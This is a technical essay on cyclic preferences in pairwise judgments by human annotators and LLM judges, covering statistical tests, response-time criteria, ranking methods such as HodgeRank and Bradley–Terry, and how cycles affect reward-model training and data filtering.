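More repeats let a researcher relax the assumption. Deng, Kellen and Hotaling (2026), in *Toward the cognitive modeling of dynamic decision making*, showed 50 people the same multistage decision problems four times in one session, with the details rearranged. The researchers used the model to estimate how many people planned ahead, and allowed strategies and error rates to change halfway through. The same approach could work for transitivity, but it would double the number of judgments in each session.

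### What the design would cost

Asking an annotator about every pair in a set of three items takes three judgments, or six with the repeats that the true-and-error model needs. Thirty sessions, as in Birnbaum's study, would take 180 judgments per triad for each annotator, compared with 60 in Tversky's design.

Birnbaum's students made 780 choices in less than two hours, or about nine seconds per choice. If an annotator needed two minutes to read and compare two chatbot answers, 180 judgments would take six hours. All 780 would take 26 hours, even though they cover only four triads.

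A less demanding option is to ask 100 annotators to judge the same triad twice, which takes 600 judgments in total but only 12 minutes of each person's time. This can estimate how many annotators have cyclic preferences about those three answers, but is much less reliable for identifying which ones do.

Another option is to give one annotator 30 different triads and have her judge each one twice. This also takes 180 judgments and would better suit a project that needs to know how often her choices are cyclic across many prompts. If she has an underlying ranking for every triad but errs 20% of the time on each pair, she should make the same cyclic choices twice in about 1.7% of triads. The chance of this happening in three or more of the 30 triads is about 1.5%.

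This shortcut can fail because it assumes equal error rates. If two answers in a triad are almost equally good, an annotator with a ranking could repeat the same cycle up to a quarter of the time. The 90 repeated pairs also give only a rough estimate of her average error rate. If she reversed 32% of her answers, the rate could plausibly be between 0.13 and 0.30.

A project could use the shortcut to find triads with repeated cycles, then ask the annotator about one of them in 20 new rounds. That would take another 60 judgments, or two hours. If she holds a ranking whenever she makes a choice and errs at most half the time on any pair, she should produce the same cycle in at most half of the new rounds on average. This is true whether she keeps one ranking throughout or draws a new one for every choice. If her answers were independent apart from any shared ranking, she would have at most about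 a 2% chance of producing the cycle in 15 or more of the 20 rounds.

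## Using response times to separate noise from preference

If an annotator's cycles are errors, they should mostly involve pairs that she finds hard to compare. A cycle made of quick, easy choices would need another explanation. Fosgerau and Rehbeck (2023) proved in *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* that choices alone cannot distinguish a large class of cyclic preferences from transitive preferences that vary at random, so researchers need another kind of data. Response times are an obvious candidate because software can record them with almost no extra effort.

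### Cycles made only of fast choices

When one option is clearly better, people choose it more consistently and more quickly. Psychologists have documented both effects for over a century, first in judgments of things like brightness and later in choices between gambles. Slow choices therefore tend to be close ones, where errors are more likely.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used this to re-examine two existing sets of choices between gambles. The first is from *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* (Kalenscher, Tobler and colleagues, 2010), which adapted Tversky's experiment for a brain scanner. Its five gambles ranged from a 29% chance of $500 to a 41% chance of $400. Participants judged each pair 20 times, with four seconds for each choice. The second is from *Individual differences in the algebraic structure of preferences* (Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro, 2015). Sixty people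 judged 20 pairs of gambles 12 times in each of four conditions, which varied the type of chart and whether there was a time limit.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues called a pair fast if the participant's average time for it was below their median time for all decisions. They then looked for cycles of three or more gambles in each participant's majority choices. In Davis-Stober and colleagues' data, 20.6% of the possible cycles occurred, and 54% of these consisted only of fast pairs. In Kalenscher and colleagues' data, 15.4% occurred, and 90% of these consisted only of fast pairs.

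The significance of the 90% figure depends on how many pairs were fast overall. If half of a participant's ten pairs were fast, at most two of the ten possible sets of three gambles could consist only of fast pairs. Nearly all the cycles would be very unlikely to fall within those two sets, so most pairs probably counted as fast. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues do not report how often transitive sets consisted only of fast pairs, which we would need for comparison.

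### The response-time criterion

A split into fast and slow is crude, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also use a stricter criterion. It reveals a preference for x over y if, at every time t,

P(x,y) F(x,y)(t) ≥ P(y,x) F(y,x)(t).

P(x,y) is the probability that the person chooses x over y, and F(x,y)(t) is the share of those choices that she makes within time t. Their product is the probability that she chooses x within that time. The criterion therefore requires that, for every t, she chooses x within time t at least as often as she chooses y. The preference is strict if she chooses x more often for at least one t.

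Suppose two annotators each compare two answers about bread, A and B, 20 times, and both choose A 12 times. The table shows how many times each annotator had chosen A and B by each of four deadlines.

| Annotator | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 40 seconds | 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | A 3, B 1 | A 7, B 3 | A 10, B 5 | A 12, B 8 |
| Eve | A 1, B 4 | A 4, B 6 | A 9, B 7 | A 12, B 8 |

At 20 seconds, the two sides of the inequality for Dana are 0.6 × 3/12 = 0.15 and 0.4 × 1/8 = 0.05. If A also leads at all the times between those shown, the criterion reveals that she prefers A. For Eve, the two sides are 0.05 and 0.20, so the criterion doesn't reveal which option she prefers, although she chose A as often as Dana did.

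The criterion comes from *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018), which explains why a majority of choices isn't enough to establish a preference. Eve might prefer A by one point on 60% of occasions and B by four points on the other 40%. She would usually choose A, but on average she favours B by one point (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1). She would choose B more quickly than A, because her preference is stronger on those occasions.

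In this model, a preference for x over y means that the average margin in favour of x is positive. If larger margins always produce faster choices, the choices made before a given deadline are those whose margin exceeds some size m. The criterion then implies that margins larger than m favour x at least as often as y, for every m. The average margin is

∫₀^∞ [Pr(x leads by more than m) − Pr(y leads by more than m)] dm,

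so it cannot be negative if the criterion holds.

Response times could distinguish cyclic preferences from a mixture of rankings. Jim's adviser, who picks whichever meeting place is closer, chooses A over B on Mondays and Fridays and B over A on Wednesdays. Suppose neighbouring places in each day's ranking are one block apart. A is one block closer than B on Mondays and Fridays, but B is two blocks closer on Wednesdays, so she should choose B faster than A. The criterion is therefore not met, which is the correct result for a mixture of rankings. On any given day, her margins for A over B, B over C, and C over A add up to zero. Their averages across days must also add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive, whichever rankings she switches between.

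If the criterion reveals a cycle, the person's choice probabilities also violate weak stochastic transitivity, unless every probability in the cycle is exactly one half. At a late enough deadline, both F terms equal 1 and the inequality becomes P(x,y) ≥ P(y,x), so every revealed preference agrees with the majority of choices. A violation of weak stochastic transitivity doesn't guarantee a revealed cycle, because a majority choice may fail the criterion at an earlier deadline.

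Two participants in the scanner experiment illustrate the difference. Participant 26 chose $500 over $475 in 55% of trials, $475 over $450 in 80%, and $450 over $500 in 60%. The last preference failed the criterion, so this cycle may be noise. Participant 27 chose $400 over $425 in 65% of trials, $425 over $450 in 90%, and $450 over $400 in 60%. All three preferences met the criterion, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that, if stronger preferences produce faster choices, no transitive model with noise can explain them.

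### How many cycles met the criterion

| Result, averaged over participants | Davis-Stober and colleagues' data | Kalenscher and colleagues' data |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that revealed a preference | 57% | 77% |
| Possible cycles in which every pair revealed a preference | 21% | 54% |
| Share of those in which the preferences were cyclic | 19% | 14% |
| Violations of weak stochastic transitivity that met the criterion | 19% | 40% |

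In the scanner data, the share of cyclic preferences in the third row ranged from 0% to 50% across individuals, with a median of 9%. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues compare that row with the overall rates of violation, which were about 21% and 15% in the two data sets. They argue that if most violations were noise, the rate should drop sharply once the criterion has removed the doubtful pairs. It hardly changed, so they conclude that both data sets contain genuinely cyclic preferences.

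The proof concerns a person's true probabilities and response times, however, and 12 or 20 choices give only a rough estimate of these. Suppose someone flips a coin for every choice and takes a random time over it. If we list the choices from fastest to slowest, the criterion reveals a preference whenever one option never falls behind the other as we count down the list. With 20 choices, this happens 35% of the time. With 12 choices, the number per pair in each of Davis-Stober and colleagues' conditions, it happens 45% of the time. (These figures ignore the smoothing that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues apply to the response times.)

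When all three pairs in a triad pass the criterion, a coin flipper's "revealed" preferences are cyclic 25% of the time, the same as without the criterion. Pure chance would therefore also produce a rate that hardly changes. The participants were not all flipping coins, since more of their pairs revealed a preference than chance would produce. But the analysis needs a significance test, or at least a simulation of how many cycles transitive people would produce with so few repeats.

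Some of the published counts also look wrong. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues list the cycles that most often met the criterion in Davis-Stober and colleagues' data, including a cycle of four gambles and its reverse. They report the cycle in 24 of the 44 cases where every pair revealed a preference, and the reverse in 32 of 56. Both involve the same four pairs, so the totals should be equal, and the two shares cannot add up to more than 100%, as these do. They also report 306 possible cycles in the scanner data, but five gambles can form only 74, even counting each direction separately. The overall percentages may therefore also be unreliable.

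Alós-Ferrer and colleagues have circulated the paper since 2022. The version discussed here dates from May 2024, and no journal version seems to have appeared.

### The same data without response times

Kalenscher and colleagues had used a simpler measure of intransitivity, the smallest adjustment to a participant's choices that would remove every cycle, as a share of the largest possible adjustment. They simulated 25,000 people who had transitive preferences but made errors, and fewer than 5% scored above 0.3. With 0.3 as the cut-off, 18 of the 30 participants count as intransitive. These 18 tended to choose the larger prize when two gambles were similar and the better odds when they were very different, as Tversky had predicted.

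Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) objected, in a commentary with the same title, that no model of choice justified the index. They fitted several models to each participant's choices and calculated a Bayes factor for each model, which measures how much better or worse it did than a model with no restrictions. They treated values above about 3.2 as strong evidence for a model.

| Best model | Participants |
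|---|---|
| One ranking with errors (weak stochastic transitivity) | 8 |
| Mixture of rankings | 6 |
| Mixture of lexicographic semiorders, which can be cyclic | 4 |
| No restrictions | 3 |
| Not enough evidence | 9 |

Only seven of the 30 participants needed a model that allows cyclic preferences, but Brown and colleagues did not show that the other 23 were transitive. Of the 18 people whom the index classifies as intransitive, they assigned only three to a transitive model and left nine undecided. Two of those nine had strong evidence against both transitive models, but no alternative did well enough to be selected. The Bayes factors gave strong evidence against both transitive models for eight of the 30 participants overall.

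The two reanalyses therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Brown and colleagues classify people, while Alós-Ferrer and colleagues average over cycles, so a minority of people with many cycles can produce a substantial rate. Eight people whose choices are strong evidence against both transitive models would be enough to support Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' main claim that some preferences are cyclic. That result would also agree with Birnbaum's later finding, from repeated answers, that seven of 22 students had cyclic preferences at least some of the time.

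The two papers seem to disagree about participant 27, whose cycle Alós-Ferrer and colleagues present as genuine. If both papers number the participants in the same way, Brown and colleagues found that a mixture of rankings explained this person's choices best, with a Bayes factor of 6.7. Both could be right in principle, because a mixture can reproduce many choice proportions, and response times might still show that the person wasn't switching between rankings.

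But participant 27's cycle is weak evidence by itself. The three proportions sum to 2.15, above the limit of 2 for a mixture of rankings, but the excess is smaller than its standard error of about 0.17. The cycle also depends on this person choosing $450 over $400 in 12 of 20 trials. Someone who slightly preferred the $400 gamble, with a 45% chance of choosing $450 on each trial, would still choose $450 at least 12 times in 20 with a probability of about 13%. Brown and colleagues' method allows for this uncertainty, while Alós-Ferrer and colleagues apply their criterion as if the observed proportions were exact.

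### Does speed measure strength of preference?

Even with unlimited data, the criterion works only if stronger preferences produce faster choices. There is extensive laboratory evidence that they do, and *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) cites similar findings from outside the laboratory. For example, journal editors take longer to decide on papers of borderline quality.

Response times also point towards noise in the related problem of preference reversals, where people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Alós-Ferrer, Granic and colleagues (2016), in *Preference Reversals*, found that these inconsistent choices took significantly longer than consistent ones, and explained the reversals partly by imprecise preferences.

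Benkert and colleagues point out that the criterion also assumes that strength of preference is related to response speed in the same way for both options, which may not hold for gambles. In the scanner experiment, participants saw the prize as a number and the chance of winning as the green part of a bar. If they could read the number faster than they could judge the bar, they would choose the larger prize quickly even when they only slightly preferred it. The criterion could then wrongly indicate a preference for the larger prize in someone who, on average, preferred the better odds.

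Fast choices can also be careless. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply that distraction usually makes people slower, and that cycles were about as common in the second half of each session as in the first. The time limit made little difference, since participants missed it in only about 1% of trials. These checks address fatigue and time pressure better than they address habit. Participants took only about 1.5 seconds per choice in the scanner and 2 seconds in the other experiment without a time limit. Someone making hundreds of such choices may settle on a shortcut, such as taking the larger prize unless the odds look very different. This shortcut would produce fast, consistent cycles, but the person might abandon it if the stakes were higher.

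The scanner experiment included 240 control choices in which one gamble was plainly better, which should have exposed carelessness. Kalenscher and colleagues report that every participant always chose the better gamble. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, who reanalyzed the same data, report that participants chose the worse one about 22% of the time. If the 22% figure is right, many choices were careless; otherwise, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues may have misread some of the data.

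### Response times for long AI responses

An annotator may spend two minutes reading a pair of chatbot answers and only a few seconds deciding. A constant reading time would not be a problem, because the criterion compares choices of A with choices of B within one pair. But reading time varies with interruptions, tiredness and how carefully she rereads the text. If it varies by 20 seconds while a hard decision takes only three seconds longer than an easy one, the recorded times will contain little information about her preference.

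*Time Will Tell* shows that, under common assumptions, the criterion can still recover a real preference when independent noise is added to the response times. But noise can also make the criterion too easy to satisfy. If response times are unrelated to the choice, F(x,y) and F(y,x) are the same, and the criterion requires only that the annotator choose x at least half the time. With enough repeats, it would then reveal a cycle even for someone like Jim's adviser, who has a ranking every day. Benkert and colleagues' extension to noisy times therefore uses such conditions to test whether a property could hold, and satisfying them no longer proves that it does.

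A project could reduce the noise in response times by letting the annotator read both answers first and starting the clock when the voting buttons appear. But she may decide while reading, and the recorded time would then mostly measure how quickly she clicks.

Memory is as much of a problem here as for the true-and-error model. An annotator who remembers her earlier choices can repeat them quickly, so a cycle that began as a mistake would meet the criterion.

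## Building a ranking from choices that contain cycles

An analyst who needs a ranking has to deal with the cycles in an annotator's choices, and the right method depends on what caused them. In the earlier example with five answers about bread, the annotator prefers A to every other answer and every other answer to E, but she picks B over C, C over D, and D over B. The table compares her with a second annotator, who follows the ranking ABCDE except for picking E over A.

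| Method | Cycle among B, C and D | ABCDE, except E over A |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the fewest choices | ABCDE, ACDBE or ADBCE | ABCDE |
| Count wins, or fit Bradley–Terry scores | A, then B, C and D tied, then E | A and B tied, then C, then D and E tied |
| Merge cycles into ties | A, then B, C and D tied, then E | All five tied |
| HodgeRank scores | Same as counting wins | Same as counting wins |

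### Reversing the fewest choices

A minimum feedback arc set is the smallest set of choices that an analyst must reverse or drop to remove every cycle. When there is one choice per pair, finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices is called Slater's problem. Kemeny's problem is the version for combining several rankings, and it gives more weight to pairs on which the rankings mostly agree.

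For the first annotator, reversing any one of the three choices among B, C and D removes the cycle. This gives three equally good rankings, and each of the three answers comes second in one, third in another and fourth in the last. Software that returns only one ranking has to choose among them arbitrarily, perhaps by the order of the answers in the file. Repeated judgments can break the tie. If she picked B over C 18 times out of 20, C over D 17 times and D over B only 12 times, the ranking ABCDE contradicts the fewest judgments.

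The error view justifies this method. If an annotator has one ranking and the same chance of erring on every pair, below 50%, the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices is the one most likely to have produced them. That ranking may still have a low probability of being correct. If the first annotator errs 10% of the time and all 120 rankings were equally plausible beforehand, each of the three best rankings has only a 24% chance of being hers. Her choice of D over B has about a 37% chance of being a mistake, so reversing it is more likely to introduce an error than to correct one. The second annotator's choice of E over A, however, has about a 96% chance of being a mistake, because all three of her circular triads include it.

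Dropping a doubtful choice is therefore safer than reversing it. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drop such choices and then score each answer by its wins minus its losses. Without the choice of D over B, the five answers score 4, 1, 0, −1 and −4. Reversing that choice would give 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, which doubles the gaps between B, C and D.

If an annotator's preferences are cyclic, repairing the cycle discards a real preference. Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may do this. In *Are inconsistent decisions better?*, Linares found that judgments did not represent people's preferences better after the intransitive ones were removed. According to *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries*, 18 students in that experiment compared cars, an algorithm removed the inconsistencies, and most of the students said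 the result was no improvement. This doesn't show that their preferences were cyclic, since the algorithm may have changed the wrong judgments.

Finding the best ranking is easy for five answers but hard for many. Ten answers have 3.6 million possible rankings, and 20 have about 2.4 billion billion. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can solve every large case in a reasonable time. Song, Yang and Zang (2026), in *Tournament Ranking*, note that it is NP-hard even when every pair has been compared. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (2026) shows that combining as few as three rankings is NP-hard.

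Several approximations are available:

- **Sorting by wins:** *Minimizing Time-to-Rank* (2019) cites a proof that this contradicts at most five times as many choices as the best ranking does.
- **A greedy method:** Liu, Zhang and colleagues use one published by Peter Eades and colleagues in 1993. It moves any answer with no losses to the front and any answer with no wins to the back. When neither kind remains, it takes the answer with the most wins minus losses, and then repeats the process. For the first annotator, it always finds one of the three best rankings.
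- **An approximation scheme:** This can get as close to the minimum as the analyst wants, but the running time rises steeply with the precision.

These methods are rarely necessary for one annotator, who usually judges only a few answers at a time. Gupta and Kumar found exact solutions for sets of eight summaries, although removing the cycles hardly changed how well the rankings agreed with people's rankings. With five answers, an analyst can check by hand the smallest number of choices that must be removed to break every cycle. Song, Yang and Zang cite a proof that this number equals the largest number of cycles that share no choices.

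### Counting wins and fitting scores

Counting wins leaves B, C and D tied with two each. Bradley–Terry scores give the same order whenever the annotator has judged every pair equally often. In the best-fitting model, each answer's expected number of wins equals its actual number, and a higher score always means more expected wins. The model therefore gives B, C and D equal scores and treats every choice among them as a coin flip. (A never loses and E never wins, so their best-fitting scores would be infinite unless the software penalises extreme scores.)

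Ranking answers by their total wins makes sense if the annotator errs more often on close pairs, because a cycle then suggests that the answers are about equally good. It also makes sense if she switches between rankings, because an answer's expected number of wins is the average number of answers she ranks below it. But the totals don't show which answer beat which. An annotator who always picks B over C, C over D, and D over B produces the same scores as one who has no preference among them.

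Ranking answers by their wins and choosing the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices can give different results even when there is no cycle. Suppose an annotator ranks three answers ABC 55% of the time and BCA the other 45%. She picks A over B 55% of the time, A over C 55% of the time, and B over C every time. The ranking ABC contradicts the fewest choices, but B wins 72.5% of its comparisons and A only 55%. A is her favourite more often, but she ranks it last 45% of the time, while B is never worse than second. Which answer is better depends on whether it matters more to pick her most frequent favourite or to avoid an answer she sometimes ranks last.

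Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, explain that if one item beats every other, Kemeny's method always ranks it first, but counting wins may not. They also cite a theorem that each method must rank the other's first-place item above the other's last-place item, but the two orders can otherwise differ in any way.

### Merging cycles into ties

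Another approach treats all the answers in a cycle as tied. Two answers belong to the same group if a chain of the annotator's choices leads from the first to the second and another chain leads back. If she has judged every pair, all the choices between any two groups favour the same group, so the groups form a ranking. For the first annotator, the ranking is A, then B, C and D together, then E.

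Merging the answers in a cycle into a tied group doesn't reverse any of the annotator's choices, which makes it attractive if her preferences are cyclic. But it discards every choice within the group, so it poorly describes the preferences of an annotator who reliably prefers one of those answers to another. It suits an annotator who is nearly indifferent among them.

A single error can also erase most of a ranking. The second annotator made nine choices that fit ABCDE and one that didn't, yet merging leaves all five answers tied. Cycles become more common as the number of answers grows. In Liu, Zhang and colleagues' simulations with 8 to 12 answers, an error rate of 10% produced at least one cycle about 95% of the time. If errors are the likely cause, the analyst should check whether a single choice is responsible before merging the answers.

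### Separating scores from circulation

Jiang and colleagues' HodgeRank method, like Singh and Davidov's test, splits the choices into a part that scores can explain and a part that circulates. For win-or-lose choices, the analyst records each choice as +1 for the winner over the loser and −1 for the loser over the winner. HodgeRank then finds the scores whose differences fit these numbers with the smallest sum of squared errors. If the annotator has judged every pair once, each answer's score is its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of answers.

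The table shows the split for a cycle among three answers and for a consistent ranking:

| Choices | Part | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | Recorded | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cycle | Explained by scores | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cycle | Circulating | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ranking ABC | Recorded | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Ranking ABC | Explained by scores | 2/3 | 2/3 | −4/3 |
| Ranking ABC | Circulating | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

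In the cycle, each answer has one win and one loss, so all the scores are zero and the circulating part is the entire total. The consistent ranking also has a circulating part, which is 11% of the total sum of squares, because scores that put A one point above B and B one point above C would put A two points above C, but a recorded win always counts as one.

Choices can therefore have a circulating part even when they contain no cycle. For five answers, the circulating part is 20% of the total in a perfect ranking, and each circular triad adds 16 percentage points. The first annotator's is 36%, which corresponds to one circular triad. When an annotator chooses exactly once between every pair, the size of the circulating part gives the same information as the triad count.

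The split is more informative when the annotator grades her preferences, judges pairs repeatedly or skips some pairs. If she picks A over B, B over C, C over D, and D over A but never judges the other two pairs, HodgeRank detects the cycle even though there is no complete triad to count. It can also show which choices are most inconsistent. For the first annotator, the circulating part is 1 on each of the three choices among B, C and D, and smaller on all the others.

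Jiang and colleagues call the size of the circulating part a "certificate of reliability" for the scores, because the scores describe the choices well when it is small. When it is large, the broad order may still be sound, provided the circulation is confined to groups of similar items. In their example, people disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first.

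An analyst can't tell from the size of the circulating part what caused it. Jiang and colleagues don't assume that it is noise, and note that one person judging by several criteria may produce it. Using HodgeRank therefore doesn't commit the analyst to any one explanation, as long as they keep both the scores and the circulating part. An analyst who keeps only the scores loses the same information as one who counts wins.

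### Asking again and allowing ties

Asking the annotator again helps if her cycles come from errors. If she has one ranking and makes errors in 20% of her choices, taking the majority of three answers for each pair reduces her rate of circular triads from 16% to about 9%. But if she draws a new ranking at random from ABC, BCA and CAB for every choice, this raises the rate from 33% to 42%. If her preferences are cyclic, she will probably repeat the cycle, as some of Butler and Pogrebna's students did.

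A different approach is to show people their inconsistency and let them decide what to change. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked participants whether they wanted certain rules to make choices between gambles for them. Transitivity appealed to 83%, but 43% of those people then violated it in their own choices. When the experimenters pointed out the 41 violations, participants responded as follows:

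| Response | Share of violations |
|---|---|
| Changed their choices to satisfy transitivity | 66% |
| Left the inconsistency | 17% |
| Made changes but remained inconsistent | 12% |
| Gave up the rule | 5% |

Participants weren't simply obeying the rules they had selected. A few had selected the opposite of transitivity, a rule under which someone who prefers A to B and B to C must choose C over A. They violated this rule 22 times, never changed their choices to satisfy it, and gave it up in half of the cases.

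Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed these data and found that people were clearly more willing to correct violations of a standard rule than violations of its opposite for only two of the six rules, transitivity and one other. Their new experiment tested the other rule, so the result for transitivity still rests on a small sample.

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) used a modified version of the experiment and reached a less favourable conclusion. Among violations with a clear interpretation, nearly 70% were intentional. That figure combines transitivity with three other rules, so the share for transitivity alone may be different. People who revise their choices may also be choosing a ranking to be consistent, rather than remembering one they already had.

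Allowing ties also reduces cycles. Liu, Zhang and colleagues gave an LLM judge two nearly identical prompts for comparing sets of four responses. One told it to find a clear winner whenever possible, and the other told it to declare a tie whenever in doubt. Encouraging ties reduced the share of sets with a cycle from 5.7% to 2.3%. However, turning about a quarter of the decisive choices into ties at random would remove a similar proportion of circular triads, so the drop doesn't show that the judge declared ties on the right pairs.

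The judge's accuracy also fell from 82.0% to 76.8%. The paper is inconsistent about whether ties count as wrong answers, so part of this fall may come from the scoring. For human annotators, a tie option is most useful when they are indifferent. Annotators with strong cyclic preferences would have no reason to use it.

### When the choice of method matters

The first annotator's cycle is harmless if the analyst only needs the best answer, because every method puts A first. If the cycle were among the top three answers, her choices alone could not justify picking one of them. The method also matters when later steps, such as training, use the gaps between scores.

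Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a language model with rewards calculated in different ways from an LLM judge's choices. They then measured how often the model won comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests:

| Method | Win rate | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Drop choices that contradict the greedy ranking | 52.9% | 1.1 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5% | 1.0 |
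| Count wins | 51.6% | 1.0 |
| Drop a random choice from each cycle | 51.6% | 0.9 |
| Plackett–Luce (Bradley–Terry for pairs) | 51.5% | 1.5 |
| Reverse a random choice in each cycle | 51.0% | 1.0 |

The differences are small, and at least one of them is probably due to chance. The training procedure rescales the rewards within each group of responses, so HodgeRank and counting wins should give identical rewards if a tie counts as half a win. Yet their results differ by 0.9 points, more than twice the gap between HodgeRank and the best method.

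## Cycles in the data that train reward models

An analyst who builds a ranking can look for cycles and decide how to treat them, but developers who train a reward model usually don't. They give the network one pair at a time, and the Bradley–Terry loss determines what happens to any cycle in the data.

### What the loss does with a cycle

Suppose the data contain the bread annotator's three choices, A over B, B over C, and C over A. The loss for each choice is ln(1 + e^−d), where d is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's. The three differences, r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A), add up to zero, so raising one lowers at least one other. Compared with a difference of zero, a difference of 1 reduces the loss on a pair by 0.38, but a difference of −1 increases it by 0.62. The total loss is therefore lowest when all three answers have the same reward.

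The best fit gives the answers equal rewards. Its loss is ln 2, or about 0.693, per pair, the same as that of a network that has learned nothing and predicts 50% for every pair. At equal rewards, each choice pushes the winner's reward up and the loser's down by the same amount. Every answer wins once and loses once, so these changes cancel.

One more label is enough to break the tie. If the data contain A over B twice, the best fit changes as follows:

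| Labels | r(A) | r(B) | r(C) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cycle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| The cycle, with A over B twice | 0.42 | −0.42 | 0 | 0.642 |

The new order is A, C, B, which contradicts two of the four labels, whereas A, B, C would contradict only one. Minimising the loss gives A, C, B because A won two comparisons and lost one, C won one and lost one, and B won one and lost two. If the repeated label were B over C instead, B would come first, and if it were C over A, C would come first. If an annotator's preferences really are cyclic, the winner depends on which pair the project happened to show her most often.

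Later training can magnify this small difference. Reinforcement learning usually penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. If the penalty has weight β, the ideal final probability of each answer is its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. If the chatbot began by giving the three answers equally often and β is 0.1, it would end up giving A about 98% of the time because of one extra label.

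A real network's rewards won't match this arithmetic exactly, because the network uses the same parameters for every prompt and is often trained on each label only once or twice. If it has learned from other prompts to reward accuracy, it will also give the most accurate bread answer a higher reward. The cycle's three labels will then bring the rewards only slightly closer together.

### Why an annotator's cycles rarely appear

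Most preference datasets record a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. If the choices about one prompt form a cycle, different people may have made them.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a dataset of 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. They removed duplicates by keeping only one record for each combination of conversation, chosen response and rejected response. If a source contained 18 choices of A over B and 2 of B over A, this step would leave one of each. The strong preference for A would then look like indifference, and nobody could estimate an error rate from the repeats.

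Two of the three methods below for removing cycles work on the choices of LLM judges, which can easily compare every pair of responses, and the third works on pooled data.

### Removing cycles before training a judge

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, remove cycles from data that teach a small model to act as a judge. A larger model, Qwen2.5-Max, first compares every pair of responses to a question in both orders. If it picks the same response both times, that response wins. If its choice changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie. The filter then works in three steps:

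1. It finds groups of responses in which a chain of wins or ties leads from any response to any other and back, as when merging cycles into ties.
2. Within each group, it ranks the responses by their number of wins and treats equal totals as ties.
3. It keeps only the original verdicts that agree with this new order, along with all verdicts between groups.

The three bread answers have equal totals, so the filter discards all three choices. The filter can discard much more than necessary. In Yu and colleagues' example with four responses, B beats A and D, D beats A and C, A beats C, and C beats B. Dropping the choice of C over B would leave the ranking BDAC. The filter drops that choice and two of the other five, because B ties with D on wins and A ties with C.

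Yu and colleagues tested the filter on five sets of questions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests. They used responses from 14 language models for training and from seven others for testing. The filter removed about 19% of the 146,510 verdicts. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B as judges on the full data, the filtered data, and data with a random 20% removed. Each judge then compared the test responses to the same set of questions it had trained on. The table gives the average share of these responses that belonged to a non-transitive group.

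| Training data | Responses in a non-transitive group |
|---|---|
| All verdicts | 59.9% |
| 20% deleted at random | 60.1% |
| Filtered | 46.7% |

The random deletion shows that having less data did not cause the improvement, but removing cycles may not have caused it either, because the filter also removes signs of position bias, a judge's tendency to favour whichever response comes first or second. When the larger model's verdict changes with the order of two responses, they always fall into the same group, and the filter drops at least one of the two verdicts.

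The measure of success also conflates order dependence with cycles. Suppose a judge prefers A to B and B to C, but its choice between A and C depends on the order in which they appear. All three responses count as non-transitive, although the judge never produced a strict cycle. A judge that learned only to ignore position would therefore score better. Separating the two effects would require a version of the filter that removed order-dependent verdicts but kept the cycles.

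Filtering the data barely raised agreement with people, from 66.5% to 67.1% on average across the five training sets. This is a difference of about four questions on a test of about 650.

Yu and colleagues blame low-quality training data for the cycles, but their appendix gives two possible causes. The responses may be too similar to tell apart, which fits the view that cycles are errors. Or the judge may be using majority rule, picking whichever response wins on two of three qualities: rigour, vividness and richness. The filter treats both kinds of cycle the same way, and they did not test which kind was more common.

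### Removing cycles during training

*Voting with the Graph*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, proposes Topological Consensus Rewards, a method that removes cycles while a chatbot is learning. The chatbot writes several responses to a prompt, and an LLM judge compares every pair. The method orders the responses with the greedy procedure from the last section, drops the choices that contradict that order, and scores each response by its remaining wins minus losses. Training then rescales the scores for that prompt to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

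This rescaling gives a pure cycle the same scores as a consistent ranking. All three bread answers have one win and one loss, so the greedy procedure has to start with an arbitrary one. If it starts with A, it drops the choice of C over A, which leaves scores of 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. A consistent ranking ABC would give 2, 0 and −2, which become identical to the cycle's scores after rescaling. The chatbot therefore learns to prefer A to C as strongly as if the judge had been consistent, although the judge chose C over A. Counting wins would have given all three answers the same score, and the chatbot would have learned nothing from this group.

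The experiments used Qwen3-32B as the judge and 1,000 real user requests as training prompts. On Arena-Hard, the method scored 1.3 points higher than rewarding each response by its share of wins. With five runs each and standard deviations of about 1, a gap this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. But the method also scored higher with each of four judge prompts, by 0.8 to 1.7 points, and with a second model and training algorithm, by 0.6 points.

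This comparison comes closer than Yu and colleagues' to isolating the effect of removing cycles, because the judge, prompts and training procedure stayed the same. The two rewards may still differ in how they treat ties. HodgeRank, which keeps the cyclic choices, is a better comparison. It scored 0.4 points lower, a gap much smaller than the variation between runs.

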